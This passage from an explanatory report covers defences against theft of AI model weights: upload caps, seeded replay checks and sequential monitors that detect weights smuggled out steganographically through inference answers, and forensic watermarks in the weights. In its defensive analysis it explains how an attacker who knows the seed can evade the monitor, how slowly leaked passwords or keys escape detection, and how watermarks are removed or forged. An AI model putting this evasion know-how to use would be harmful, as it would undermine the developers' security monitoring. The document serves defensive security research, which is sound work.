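None of the four rules requires a developer to mark its weights. The AI Act does require machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, pictures and sound, but these identify a model's output and would not help to trace a stolen weight file. The European code comes closest to requiring custody records. It asks signatories to keep a secure internal register of every device and location where they store unreleased weights. A developer with such a register could list the places a leaked copy might have come from, but without a mark,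 the copy itself would not help to narrow the list.

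## Detecting weights that leave through a model's answers

In Europe and California, the reporting period for a theft starts when the developer discovers it, so the developer first has to notice the theft. This is hard on inference servers, because they constantly send data to outside users. An attacker who controls a server could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. A developer can limit how much data the servers send out and check whether each answer is the one the model should have given.

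### Limiting how much the servers send

Under an egress limit, which Anthropic already uses, the shortest time a theft can take is

days = size of the weights ÷ data allowed out per day.

At 1 GB a day, a 2 TB model takes about five and a half years to copy out, and by then the developer will probably have replaced it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that thieves could shrink weights far more than standard practice suggests, which could cut some thefts from months to days. A developer should therefore set the cap based on the size of the smallest copy worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the official files.

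A public chatbot could not work under a cap of 1 GB a day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company generates around 100 billion words a day. At six bytes a word, that is 600 GB a day. A cap high enough to allow those answers would also allow a 2 TB model to leave in under four days.

Ryan Greenblatt was more hopeful about caps in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), at least for a developer's best model. He compared the size of a model with its total lifetime output. By a common rule of thumb, developers train a model on about 20 tokens for each of its weights. If customers wanted vastly more tokens than that from the finished model, the developer would have done better to spend more on training it. Greenblatt therefore expected the lifetime output to exceed the size of the weights by a few orders of magnitude at most. Prompts don't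 add to this total, because they enter the data centre and need not leave it.

He also proposed compressing the answers. The developer would keep a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, both inside and outside the protected network. The inner servers would send only what the weaker model could not predict, and the outer servers would use their copy of the weaker model to reconstruct the full answer. Greenblatt thought this might reduce the traffic to 0.1 bits per token. He imagined a future model of 100 TB that writes a short book for each of 8 billion people, or 8 × 10^14 tokens in all. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the model, so a thief could not get the whole model out even by using every outgoing bit.

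In a less encouraging experiment in the same post, Fabien Roger compressed small models' answers to below 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 looked unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the 8 billion books would take up 100 TB, the same size as the model, so a cap could no longer rule out the theft. A cap would still help, because a thief can hardly use every answer to smuggle out weights without customers noticing.

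Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, saw about a 25 per cent chance that caps could cheaply force thieves to break into the building. He gave about 60 per cent to the weaker claim that compression and caps are a useful line of defence. He expected caps to work less well for small, cheap models, which write far more text for their size. Reasoning models may have made caps more practical since then. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) argues that OpenAI's o1 and o3 probably use more computing power for each token they send to users than the original GPT-4 did. Much of that computing power goes into reasoning that can stay in the data centre.

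A cap does not stop an intruder from running the model on the developer's own servers. Greenblatt considered that less bad than losing the weights, but still a serious problem.

### Repeating an answer with the same seed

A developer that cannot cap its model's answers tightly can still examine their contents. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) does this with replay checks. The server calculates all its "random" numbers from a starting number called the seed, so anyone who has the weights and knows the seed can repeat its choices.

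Many servers pick tokens by a method called Gumbel-max sampling. The model gives every possible token a score, and the seed gives every token some random noise. The server then chooses

expected token = the token with the largest value of (score ÷ T + noise),

where T is the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more or less varied. In the earlier example of the drifting boat, "river" had a probability of 70 per cent and "canal" 10 per cent. If T is 1, the scores can be the natural logarithms of those probabilities, which are −0.36 and −2.30. Suppose the seed gives "river" noise of 0.2 and "canal" noise of 1.5. The totals are −0.16 and −0.80, so "river" beats "canal". A different seed might give "canal" noise of 3, and then "canal" would win with 0.70. Over many seeds "river" wins 70 per cent of the time, but for any one seed there is only one expected token.

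For a replay check, the developer logs each prompt and answer along with the seed. A separate, trusted machine takes a random sample of these records, calculates the expected token at every position, and compares it with the token the customer received. The machine processes the finished answer in one pass, which is typically 3 to 10 times faster than generating it. At each position it uses the customer's version of the preceding text, so one mismatch doesn't affect later comparisons.

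The developer can replay a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1 per cent of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. A 99 per cent chance of including at least 100 requires a sample of 12,460. Both samples are tiny for a service with millions of users.

A cryptographic proof that the server did the calculation correctly is a stronger guarantee than replay, but it is much less practical. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that needs about 44 minutes to produce such a proof for a single token from a small model.

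Replay can also reveal server faults, since these may cause mismatches too. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that prevented its servers from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English prompts got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in them. The bug went unnoticed for weeks. In their tests, replay could detect from 300 tokens, almost without error, whether a server was secretly running a model quantised to 4 bits.

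### Why honest servers sometimes disagree

A mismatch between a server's token and the expected one doesn't prove that something is wrong, because honest servers sometimes produce a different token too. This happens because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

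A server calculates answers for several customers together, and the number of customers can change the order in which it adds numbers. Different chips and software also change the order, which can slightly change how the results are rounded. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few of their many parts, and a tiny rounding difference can send it through different ones. These differences usually don't affect the answer, but if the two leading tokens are almost tied, a small change in their scores can change which one the model picks.

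Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98 per cent of tokens matched on replay, but a few mismatches can change an answer a lot because everything the model writes afterwards builds on them. The researchers cite a test in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times on a large Qwen model without random sampling, produced 80 different answers.

The noise seems to depend heavily on the system running the model. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's GPT-4o mini one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. They mapped the answers as a branching tree, in which about 95 per cent of points had only one continuation. When they ran a Llama model on their own machine, the share was 99.8 per cent. A developer can therefore make replay more sensitive by making its servers more consistent. Software that always adds numbers in the same order can remove much of the noise on a single type of machine, though large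 services often use several types.

### How much can still leak

The trusted machine has to accept mismatches that rounding could explain, so an attacker can still hide a small amount of data in the model's answers. If the check would accept any of n tokens at some position, the attacker's choice among them can convey at most log₂ n bits. For example, if 2 per cent of positions had two acceptable tokens (at most 1 bit each) and the rest had one (0 bits), a hidden message could average no more than 0.02 bits per token.

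Rinberg and colleagues added up the room this check leaves for hidden data in answers to 500 ordinary prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, the total was less than 0.5 per cent of what the tokens could carry without the check. A free choice from the whole vocabulary conveys about 16 bits, so the check leaves at most about 0.08 bits per token. They estimate that stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out 1 TB a day would take over 200 days instead of one.

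The bound holds for any method of hiding data that passes the check, which makes it much more useful than a test against one particular attack. But the 200-fold slowdown somewhat overstates the check's benefit. Without the check, the attacker in this comparison fills every token with stolen data, producing gibberish that customers or a simple filter would notice at once. An attacker who wants readable answers must already leak data much more slowly, so the check slows that attacker by less than a factor of 200.

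The bound also comes from ordinary prompts. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) reports that the slowdown fell to between 60 and 118 times when the attacker chose the prompts.

Rinberg and colleagues give different rates for how often the check flags honest tokens by mistake, with below 1 per cent in the abstract and 0.01 per cent in the introduction. A rate of 1 per cent would mean five false flags in a 500-token answer, compared with one in every 20 such answers at 0.01 per cent. Even the lower rate is too high for a security team to investigate every flag on a busy service.

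They suggest starting with milder responses, such as slowing down the account or server involved, or generating the answer again before sending it. If flags keep coming from the same server, the developer could isolate it and look for an intruder. They leave open how many flags should trigger an investigation, and whether to count them by user, request or machine. The choice of unit could determine whether the developer notices the attack at all, because an attacker who spreads the data over a thousand accounts may raise no suspicion in any one of them, even if every suspicious answer came from the same server.

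### Adding up evidence over many answers

A patient attacker can leave so little evidence in each answer that no single answer justifies an alarm. A developer that tests every answer separately will also eventually flag a server that isn't leaking weights.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a method that combines weak evidence from many answers and still limits false alarms. The method takes into account how clearly the expected token won, measured as the gap between the two highest totals, because a mismatch is much more suspicious when that gap is wide. In the paper's tests, honest servers disagreed with the replay on roughly 10 to 40 per cent of tokens where the gap was below about 0.04, but on less than 0.1 per cent where it was above about 2.2. Merely counting answers with a mismatch would be almost useless,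 because between 41 and 87 per cent of honest answers had at least one.

The monitor uses seven thresholds for the gap, starting at zero. An answer is suspicious at a threshold if it contains a mismatch with a gap at least that wide. Before monitoring starts, the developer collects honest answers from servers it trusts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used 125 to set the thresholds and another 125 to measure how often honest answers were suspicious at each one. Since a sample of 125 might contain unusually few suspicious answers by chance, they used a cautious upper estimate of the rate, q.

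For each threshold the monitor keeps a running score, called the evidence, which starts at 1. After every answer,

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ × (A − q)).

A is 1 if the answer was suspicious and 0 if it was quiet. λ works like the size of a bet that the server is leaking. The monitor sets λ using only earlier answers, so it can't adjust the bet after seeing the result. λ is 0 unless earlier answers were suspicious more often than q, and it never exceeds 0.5 ÷ q.

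Suppose q is 0.1, so that at most one honest answer in ten is suspicious. The largest permitted bet is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5. A suspicious answer then multiplies the evidence by

1 + 5 × (1 − 0.1) = 5.5,

and a quiet one multiplies it by

1 + 5 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.5.

If exactly one honest answer in ten is suspicious, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. Honest traffic can raise the evidence for a while, but the evidence has no upward trend. A leaking server gives suspicious answers more often, so the evidence grows quickly. At the largest bet, three suspicious answers in a row raise it from 1 to about 166, and a fourth raises it to about 915.

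The monitor averages the evidence from all seven thresholds and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. This level was chosen to limit false alarms. A gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair or unfavourable games, without borrowing, has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching £200. If the chance were higher, playing until reaching £200 would return more than £1 on average, so the games could not all have been fair or unfavourable. By the same reasoning, the chance that honest traffic ever sets off the alarm is at most 0.5 per cent. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues allow another 0.5 per cent for the possibility that the estimates of q were too low, bringing the total to 1 per cent.

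That 1 per cent chance of a false alarm covers the monitor's whole life, however many answers it checks, so a developer can run it continuously without increasing the risk. But the figure applies to each monitor separately, so a developer with a monitor on each of 10,000 servers could expect up to 100 false alarms over the monitors' lifetimes, unless it raised the threshold.

### Tests on four models

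Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated leaks from four open models. In one set of tests, the attacker controlled the server's choice of tokens but did not know the seed. In the other, the attacker knew the seed and so could use only mismatches that looked legitimate. For every setting, they drew 1,000 sequences of 250 answers and recorded whether the monitor raised an alarm. They tested three leak rates for the attacker who knew the seed, and the last column of the table lists those results from the slowest rate to the fastest.

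| Model | Honest tokens that differ on replay | Median answers before an alarm, attacker without the seed | Sequences that set off an alarm, attacker with the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0%, 45.9%, 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 5.6%, 100%, 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0%, 0%, 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Without the seed, the attacker set off the alarm in every sequence on every model, and no honest sequence did. With the seed, the attacker avoided detection almost completely on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both are mixture-of-experts models, and their honest servers disagreed with the replay three to four times as often as those of the other two models, which made the attacker harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to attribute the difference to the architecture.

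The two sets of tests also differed in leak rate. The attacker without the seed leaked between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token, while the attacker with the seed never exceeded 0.05. The faster leak must explain part of the quick detection, and the tests don't show how quickly the monitor would catch a slow attacker without the seed.

The 1,000 sequences all reuse the same 250 honest answers for each model, so the absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than 1,000 independent sequences would provide. The main support for the 1 per cent limit is mathematical.

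For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried raising an alarm at the first token that the 2025 check classed as dangerous. This rule raised an alarm on nearly every honest sequence and missed every attack without the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had never proposed raising an alarm over a single token, so the result counts against that rule more than against their check.

### What a very slow leak can carry

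On Qwen3-30B-A3B the monitor missed a leak of about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate a whole model takes an enormous amount of text. A 2 TB model is 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so

1.6 × 10^13 ÷ 0.03 ≈ 5 × 10^14 tokens.

Altman's figure of 100 billion words a day is about 133 billion tokens. Even if the attacker could use all of them, the theft would take around 11 years. A smaller copy or a busier service would shorten that time, but few attackers control all of a company's answers.

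A password, however, is short enough to leak in a handful of long answers. Twelve random characters contain about 80 bits, which at 0.03 bits per token need fewer than 2,700 tokens, or about 2,000 words. The 250 answers in the Qwen3-30B-A3B test had about 70,000 tokens, so the undetected attacker could have sent more than 2,000 bits, enough for about 26 such passwords.

Leaking a small secret, such as a password or backup key, can also put the weights at risk. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an attacker who has copied an encrypted backup needs only its key, and a 256-bit key would fit into fewer than 9,000 tokens. The best protection is to keep passwords and backup keys off the inference servers.

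The simulated attacks required an outside accomplice who could see both the model's answer and its probabilities for the most likely tokens. Anthropic's interface doesn't return these probabilities, and Google is phasing them out for its newer Gemini models. Withholding them would have stopped the simulated attacks, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues expect that slower attacks could still work.

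### What could go wrong in a real service

With replay checks, security depends less on the inference server and more on several other systems. The trusted machine that runs the checks must be out of reach of an intruder who has taken over the servers. Rinberg and colleagues suggest giving it separate hardware, its own staff and almost no outgoing connection. It only needs to report whether an answer passed, so the developer can cap its traffic far more tightly than a chatbot's.

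The logs must contain the answers that customers received. If an intruder can send one answer and log another, the trusted machine will approve an answer that nobody got. The machine also has to choose its sample unpredictably, or the intruder can work out which answers it will skip and leak the weights through those.

Control of the seed is harder to guarantee. An attacker who can influence it may leak data in answers that pass the check perfectly, so a trusted system has to generate it. To keep the seed secret from the attacker as well, the part of the system that uses it must stay separate from the part the attacker controls. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that the seed would stay secret if an attacker completely took over a server. A developer should therefore base its plans on the weaker results in the last column of the table.

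The 1 per cent limit on false alarms holds only if the monitor was calibrated on honest answers from before any break-in. If the leak had already started, it would be counted as normal. The prompts, model, hardware and software must also stay the same afterwards, but on a commercial service they change all the time. A wave of new customers or a software update can make honest answers look suspicious, or hide a leak, until the developer measures the normal rate again.

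The tests were also simpler than a real service. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues had the server handle one request at a time and limited answers to 512 tokens, while commercial servers handle many requests together. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from two types of Nvidia chip, the extra variation among honest results made the smallest of their test faults harder to detect on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Many services also speed up their answers by letting a small model draft tokens for the large one to accept or reject. The trusted machine would have to reproduce that process too, and some versions of it would give an attacker more room to hide data. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote all three replay papers with Rinberg, Karvonen and Ortega-Fernandez, but none of the papers reports a test on Anthropic's own servers.

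Finally, an attacker might bypass the text of the answers by hiding data in the timing of messages or copying the weights from a backup. Neither a cap on answers nor a replay check would reveal this. Brown and colleagues compared three defences for the weights themselves and found a forensic watermark the most promising. A watermark can still be useful after the weights have leaked.

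## A watermark that records where and when a copy was held

A watermark in a model's weights can help the developer investigate a theft by recording where the stolen copy came from. Brown and colleagues tested a forensic watermark whose payload gives a time and a place, such as the hour when a particular server loaded the model. Mistral said Miqu had a watermark but never described it, so published research is the best guide to how these marks work and how long they last.

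### Storing a bit in a sum of weights

A single weight is a poor place to store a bit, because fine-tuning or quantisation can easily change it. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, stored each bit in a sum over many weights instead. Their secret key is a table of random numbers, with a row for every bit and a column for every weight. To read bit j, the owner multiplies each weight w by the number X in its column, adds up the results and looks at the sign:

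bit j = 1 if Xⱼ₁w₁ + Xⱼ₂w₂ + … ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a layer has four weights and the owner wants them to spell the bits 1 and 1.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Sum for row 1 | Sum for row 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, row 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | | |
| Key, row 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | | |
| Weights before marking | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| Weights after marking | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

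The first bit was already 1 by chance. The second was 0, and moving every weight by 0.05 in the direction given by row 2 changed it to 1 without affecting the first. To someone without the key, the four weights look like ordinary numbers.

Uchida and colleagues made these changes during training. Training lowers a cost, which is a number that measures the model's mistakes, and they added a second cost for wrong bits:

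total cost = ordinary cost + λ × watermark cost.

The setting λ determines how much the watermark counts. For a bit that should be 1, the watermark cost is

−ln y, where y = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−sum)),

and for a bit that should be 0 it is −ln(1 − y). In the example, the second bit costs 0.74 when its sum is −0.1 and 0.64 when its sum is 0.1. If the sum were 5, the cost would be less than 0.01. Training therefore keeps pushing the sum up after the bit has become correct. This leaves a margin, and later changes to the weights have to use it up before the bit flips.

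The researchers put 256 bits into one layer of a small image classifier. The marked classifier got 7.97 per cent of test pictures wrong, compared with 8.04 per cent for an unmarked one, so the mark did no measurable harm to accuracy. They also tried simpler keys that stored each bit in one weight or in the difference between two. Unlike the random key, these distorted the overall distribution of the weights, which could reveal the mark.

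### Marking a model after training

A developer cannot retrain a large model for every server that will hold it, so each copy's mark has to be added after training. Uchida and colleagues tried changing the weights of a finished classifier directly, but the weakest setting that stored all 256 bits of the mark raised the classifier's error rate to 10.57 per cent. They stored those bits in only 576 numbers, each an average of 64 weights. Spreading a mark over many more weights allows each one to change less.

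Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues (2022), in *TATTOOED*, did this with a technique from mobile phone networks called spread spectrum. Many phones can transmit on one frequency at the same time if each multiplies its signal by its own random-looking code. A receiver that knows one phone's code can pick out that phone, and the others sound like faint noise. In a model, each bit of the watermark plays the part of a phone:

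marked weights = original weights + γ × (b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + …).

Here every bit b is +1 or −1, every code c is a random list of +1s and −1s with one entry per weight, and γ is the strength of the mark. The shift of 0.05 in the example above is a mark of this kind, with row 2 as its code. To read a bit, the owner subtracts the original weights from the found ones, multiplies the difference by the bit's code, adds up the results and takes the sign of the sum.

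Pagnotta and colleagues also used an error-correcting code, which adds check bits so that a decoder can correct some errors. They tested classifiers for images, text and audio, and report that the whole mark survived even when fine-tuning or pruning (setting some weights to zero) changed 99 per cent of the weights. Fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, but most of them only slightly, so changing 99 per cent of them this way is less drastic than it sounds.

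### The forensic watermark of 2026

Brown and colleagues applied the technique to a language model, with a payload of 128 bits. The paper's main text describes the payload as a time and an origin, while the appendix calls all 128 bits a timestamp. The payload has room for both a time and an origin, since 32 bits can number every second from 1970 to 2106, which leaves 96 for the origin.

An error-correcting code and some padding lengthened the message to 640 bits. The researchers spread these over R randomly chosen weights in a single layer and set the strength of each bit to

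γ = 6σ ÷ √R,

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, roughly their typical size. They read the mark without subtracting the original weights, so the model's own weights act as noise. When the owner multiplies the R weights by a bit's code and takes the average, the mark contributes γ and the noise is typically about σ ÷ √R. The mark is therefore about six times as strong as the noise, provided R is much larger than 640. Brown and colleagues do not give R. If it were a million, each bit would move each weight by 0.6 per cent of σ, and all 640 bits together would typically move it by about 15 per cent.

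They also steered the mark away from a direction in which training was likely to change the weights. To find one, they calculated how a training step on 2,048 tokens of ordinary text would push the chosen weights. They then removed the part of the mark that lay along this direction, g:

new mark = mark − ((mark · g) ÷ (g · g)) × g.

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In the four-weight example, the mark is (0.05, 0.05, −0.05, −0.05). If training were about to change only the first weight, the new mark would be (0, 0.05, −0.05, −0.05). The second bit would still be read as 1, with a sum of 0.05, and that training step would not change the mark.

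This step removes only one direction, and fine-tuning on other text will soon push the weights in other directions. The mark probably owes most of its durability to being spread over many weights, though the researchers did not compare marks made with and without the steering.

After the researchers fine-tuned the marked model on 1.2 million tokens, less than 3 per cent of the raw bits were wrong, and the decoder recovered the full payload. The result is good, but the test was easy. They marked one layer and assumed that others would behave similarly. They did not name the model, and the models they fine-tuned elsewhere in the paper were small, mostly with 1.5 or 7 billion weights. They also did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark.

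The fine-tuning used to test the watermark was also much shorter than the thief's in the same paper. The thief compresses the weights drastically before sending them out, then repairs the damage with further training on 50 million tokens in one experiment and a billion in another, about 40 to 800 times as much as the watermark went through. The paper also does not report whether the watermark survives the compression, so its most promising defence remains untested against the attack it describes.

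Marking the layer took 0.1 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip, with the weights and text already loaded. A developer could therefore give each server a new mark every time it loads the model. Giving 10,000 servers a new mark every hour would take one such chip less than seven hours a day. If a stolen copy contained the mark that server 212 received at 14:00, the copy probably left that server between 14:00 and 15:00, assuming the developer's log of marks is accurate.

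That reasoning assumes a quick theft. If an intruder took months to smuggle out the weights, pieces of the marked layer could come from different hours and contain different marks, and the decoder might recover none of them. A second mark that identifies only the server and never changes would help, because all the pieces from that server would contain the same one.

### Whether the code could repair the errors

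The reported error rate does not quite match the reported code. Brown and colleagues padded the 128-bit payload with zeros to 447 bits and added 64 check bits, for a total of 511 bits. According to Han's *BCH Codes*, a code of this length with 448 message bits can correct seven errors. Han's table has no entry for 447, but one message bit fewer should make no practical difference.

The paper does not compare the error rate with this limit. Three per cent of 511 bits is about 15 errors, twice as many as the code can correct. The decoder could do better by resetting the 319 message bits that are always zero, which would remove any errors in them. The other 192 bits (the payload and the check bits) would contain just under six errors on average. The paper doesn't mention this method, and even with it, random errors at a rate of 3 per cent would exceed the seven that the code can correct about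 a fifth of the time.

The most likely explanation is that the true error rate was well below 3 per cent. A mark six times as strong as the noise should produce almost no errors before fine-tuning, and the researchers found that fine-tuning hardly changed the mark's strength. So this test does not show that the code can cope with a 3 per cent error rate.

The developer can also identify a payload without the decoder. It knows every payload it has issued, so it can re-encode each one and look for the closest match to the bits in the stolen copy. This can work even when the copy has far more than seven errors.

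### The odds of a chance match

Reading an unrelated model with the key also produces 128 bits, since every sum is either positive or negative, and on average half of them will match any given payload. Researchers therefore score a weight watermark by its bit accuracy, the share of bits that match, as *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) explains. The owner has to decide what share counts as proof.

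The chance that an unrelated model matches at least 120 of 128 bits is the number of ways to get at most eight bits wrong, divided by the number of possible messages:

(C(128, 0) + C(128, 1) + … + C(128, 8)) ÷ 2^128 ≈ 4.5 × 10^−27,

where C(128, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 128. This is about 5 in 10^27. A developer that checks many payloads has more chances of a false match, but the odds are long enough to allow for that. Ten years of hourly marks on 10,000 servers would produce 876 million payloads, and the chance that an unrelated model matched any of them this well would still be only about 4 in 10^18.

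Requiring fewer matching bits gives much weaker evidence. Pagnotta and colleagues required 90 per cent of the bits to match, but they say anything above 58 per cent might count as reasonable proof. With 128 bits, about 3 per cent of unrelated models would pass the 58 per cent threshold.

These odds assume that every bit is a coin toss. This holds if the owner drew the key at random without having seen the suspect's weights, because each sum is then as likely to be positive as negative. The odds are meaningless if the owner chose the key after seeing those weights.

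### Proving that the mark came first

An accused company can claim that the developer made up the watermark after seeing the weights. This is a fair objection to the 2017 method. In *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, Yao, Song and Jin (2025) produced counterfeit keys for image classifiers marked with that method. The keys matched every bit of a freely chosen message without any change to the classifiers. A thief could use such a key to claim a stolen model as its own, and a dishonest developer could use one to claim somebody else's.

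The owner has to show that both the key and the message existed before the dispute. Reading the watermark with any key produces some message, so a dishonest owner who had fixed only the key in advance could claim afterwards that this message was the intended one.

Yao and colleagues make the message a hash of the key, and the key also decides which weights carry the mark. Working backwards from a hash to the key is practically impossible, and a forger who adjusts the key to fit the weights also changes the message. Ten forged messages matched about 49 per cent of the bits on average, no better than chance. Yao and colleagues use 256-bit messages and require 226 of the bits (88.28 per cent) to match, which a forged key would achieve with a probability below 1 in 2^128.

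A hash looks like random bits, so the message can no longer contain a readable time and place. But Yao and colleagues allow the owner to hash text together with the key, and that text could be "server 212, 14:00". To identify a stolen copy, the developer would hash each entry in its log with the key and see which result matches the message in the copy.

The developer could also keep a readable payload and deposit evidence of it in advance. Before a marked copy goes into use, the developer would hash the key together with the list of payloads and give the hash to a notary or publish it in a newspaper. The hash reveals neither the key nor the payloads. In a later dispute, the developer would show the key and the list to an expert, who would hash them again and check that the result matches the deposited hash. A match proves that the key and the list existed by the date of the deposit, so nobody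 has to trust the developer's records.

Showing the key is risky because anyone who has it knows exactly where the mark is and can remove it from other copies. A court could restrict access to the key to an independent expert. The developer could also mark several layers with different keys and reveal only one.

A thief may instead add a second watermark and claim to be the real owner. Yao and colleagues point out that the true owner can settle this by producing a copy that contains only the original watermark. The thief can't produce a copy that contains only the second one without removing the original.

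### Quantisation, merging and longer training

Ordinary quantisation does not seem to be a serious problem for weight watermarks. Rounding moves each weight slightly up or down, and over many weights these changes largely cancel out. *LineageMark* (2026) reports a test on OPT-1.3B, a small language model to which four users had each added a watermark in turn. All four watermarks were perfectly readable after quantisation to 8 bits, and each was still more than 90 per cent correct at 4 bits. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports marks in the weights that remained readable at 2 bits under two quantisation methods and at 3 bits under a third.

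A mark can still identify the model if 90 per cent of its bits are correct. For a 128-bit payload, that is about 116 bits, and an unrelated model would have about an 8 in 10^23 chance of matching that many. But 12 wrong bits would be too many for the code that Brown and colleagues used to correct, so a developer would have to compare the recovered bits with its list of payloads.

Pruning is about as harmless. In Uchida and colleagues' classifier, removing the smallest 65 per cent of the marked layer's weights left all 256 bits intact, and removing 80 per cent corrupted only two. LineageMark's four marks survived random pruning of 40 per cent of the weights, but heavier pruning damaged them.

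Merging, which spread NovelAI's stolen weights into other models, weakens a watermark more because it dilutes the mark. None of these papers appears to report what merging does to a bit pattern in the weights, but the design of the 2026 watermark allows an estimate. If the marked model makes up a share s of the merge, the mark falls to s times its original strength. The noise stays about the same if the other model's weights have a similar spread.

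| Marked model's share | Strength of the mark relative to the noise | Expected wrong bits out of 511 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 | Almost none |
| A half | 3 | Fewer than 1 |
| A quarter | 1.5 | About 34 |
| An eighth | 0.75 | About 116 |

The decoder should be able to read the payload after one equal merge but not after two. Even if the watermarked model made up only an eighth of the merged weights, the match would be far too close to be chance, since about 255 bits would be wrong in an unrelated model. If NovelAI had used such a watermark, it could probably have recognised distant descendants of its models. This estimate leaves out fine-tuning and quantisation, which people often combine with merging.

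The closest published test is of a different kind of mark, one that a detector finds in the text a model writes. *MarkTune* (2025) reports that, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detector caught 96 per cent of texts from the marked model but only 58 per cent after the model was merged in equal parts with another. Quantisation to 8 bits reduced the rate to 75 per cent. Marks in text may therefore be more fragile than marks in weights, although the models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

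Long fine-tuning is a more serious threat than any of these. *PathMark* (2026) tested marks by fine-tuning models for up to 30 passes over a new set of texts, and says that such training gradually overwrites marks placed directly in the weights. The paper proposes a rival method, which hides the mark in the paths that tokens take through a mixture-of-experts model, so its account of the older methods' weaknesses may be biased. The explanation is still plausible, because a long enough training run can change the weights more than any faint mark did.

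*Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Fingerprinting to Fine-tuning* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that fine-tuning leaves certain components of a convolutional layer unchanged under specific conditions, so a mark stored there would survive. Convolutional layers are common in image models, but most large language models have none.

### Deliberate removal

A thief who suspects a watermark will try to destroy it, and the 2017 method resists this poorly. Uchida and colleagues found that adding a second 256-bit mark flipped 30.9 per cent of the first one's bits in the smallest layer they tried, but only 0.4 per cent in the largest. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) concludes that the method is weak against intentional overwriting. Goldblum, in *Model and Data Watermarking*, a review of the field, cites a 2019 study showing that outsiders could detect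 the mark and work out its length before overwriting it.

Yao and colleagues compared the 2017 method with their own under much stronger overwriting. In the harshest test, the 2017 mark fell to 54 per cent bit accuracy, close to chance, while the classifier worked about as well as before. Their own mark stayed at 100 per cent, because the choice of weights that hold it is also part of the secret key. They assumed that the thief had limited computing power, since, they argued, anyone with more could train a model from scratch. That is reasonable for a small image classifier, but a state that stole a frontier model could easily afford to spend heavily on removing the mark.

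A thief can also rearrange a model's weights without changing its answers, after which the key points to the wrong weights. Brown and colleagues use such rearrangements elsewhere in their paper as a defence against slow theft, but did not test whether their watermark survives one. In the simplest case, the thief reorders parts of a layer, which Uchida and colleagues anticipated by averaging over those parts. In other cases, an owner who has the original weights might be able to realign the stolen copy with them before reading the watermark.

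*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking* describes a more demanding test than most. The attacker knows how the method chooses where to put the mark and deletes the parts of the model most likely to contain it. When the tester had the weights, the licensee's number was still readable in every case. This is encouraging, but the method's designers chose the attacks, and earlier designs also looked strong until someone else attacked them.

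A missing watermark therefore proves very little, because the model may never have had one or a competent thief may have removed it. A clear match is still strong evidence, no matter how many removal methods exist.

### Why the owner needs the suspect's files

The owner reads the mark by adding up weights, so they need the suspect's weight files. They can get these when a leaker puts them online, as happened with LLaMA, Miqu and NovelAI's models. But a company that runs a stolen model on its own servers shows customers only the model's answers, and Goldblum notes that a weight watermark may then be impossible to detect.

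The owner would have to get the files some other way, such as through a court order, a police search or an employee who comes forward. A court is unlikely to order a company to hand over its most valuable files on suspicion alone, but a matching query fingerprint could justify the request. If an intelligence agency keeps the model on an isolated network, the owner may never read the mark.

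## Giving each recipient a different copy

A developer gives its model to fifty partners, with a different number in the weight watermark of each copy. Months later, a copy appears online, but only behind a company's chat website, so the developer cannot read the number.

A query fingerprint works through such a website. Before sending out each partner's copy, the developer trains it to give an odd answer to a secret question, using a different question for each partner. If the website gives the odd answer to partner 17's question, it is probably running partner 17's copy.

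### Ten questions with the answer "hedgehog"

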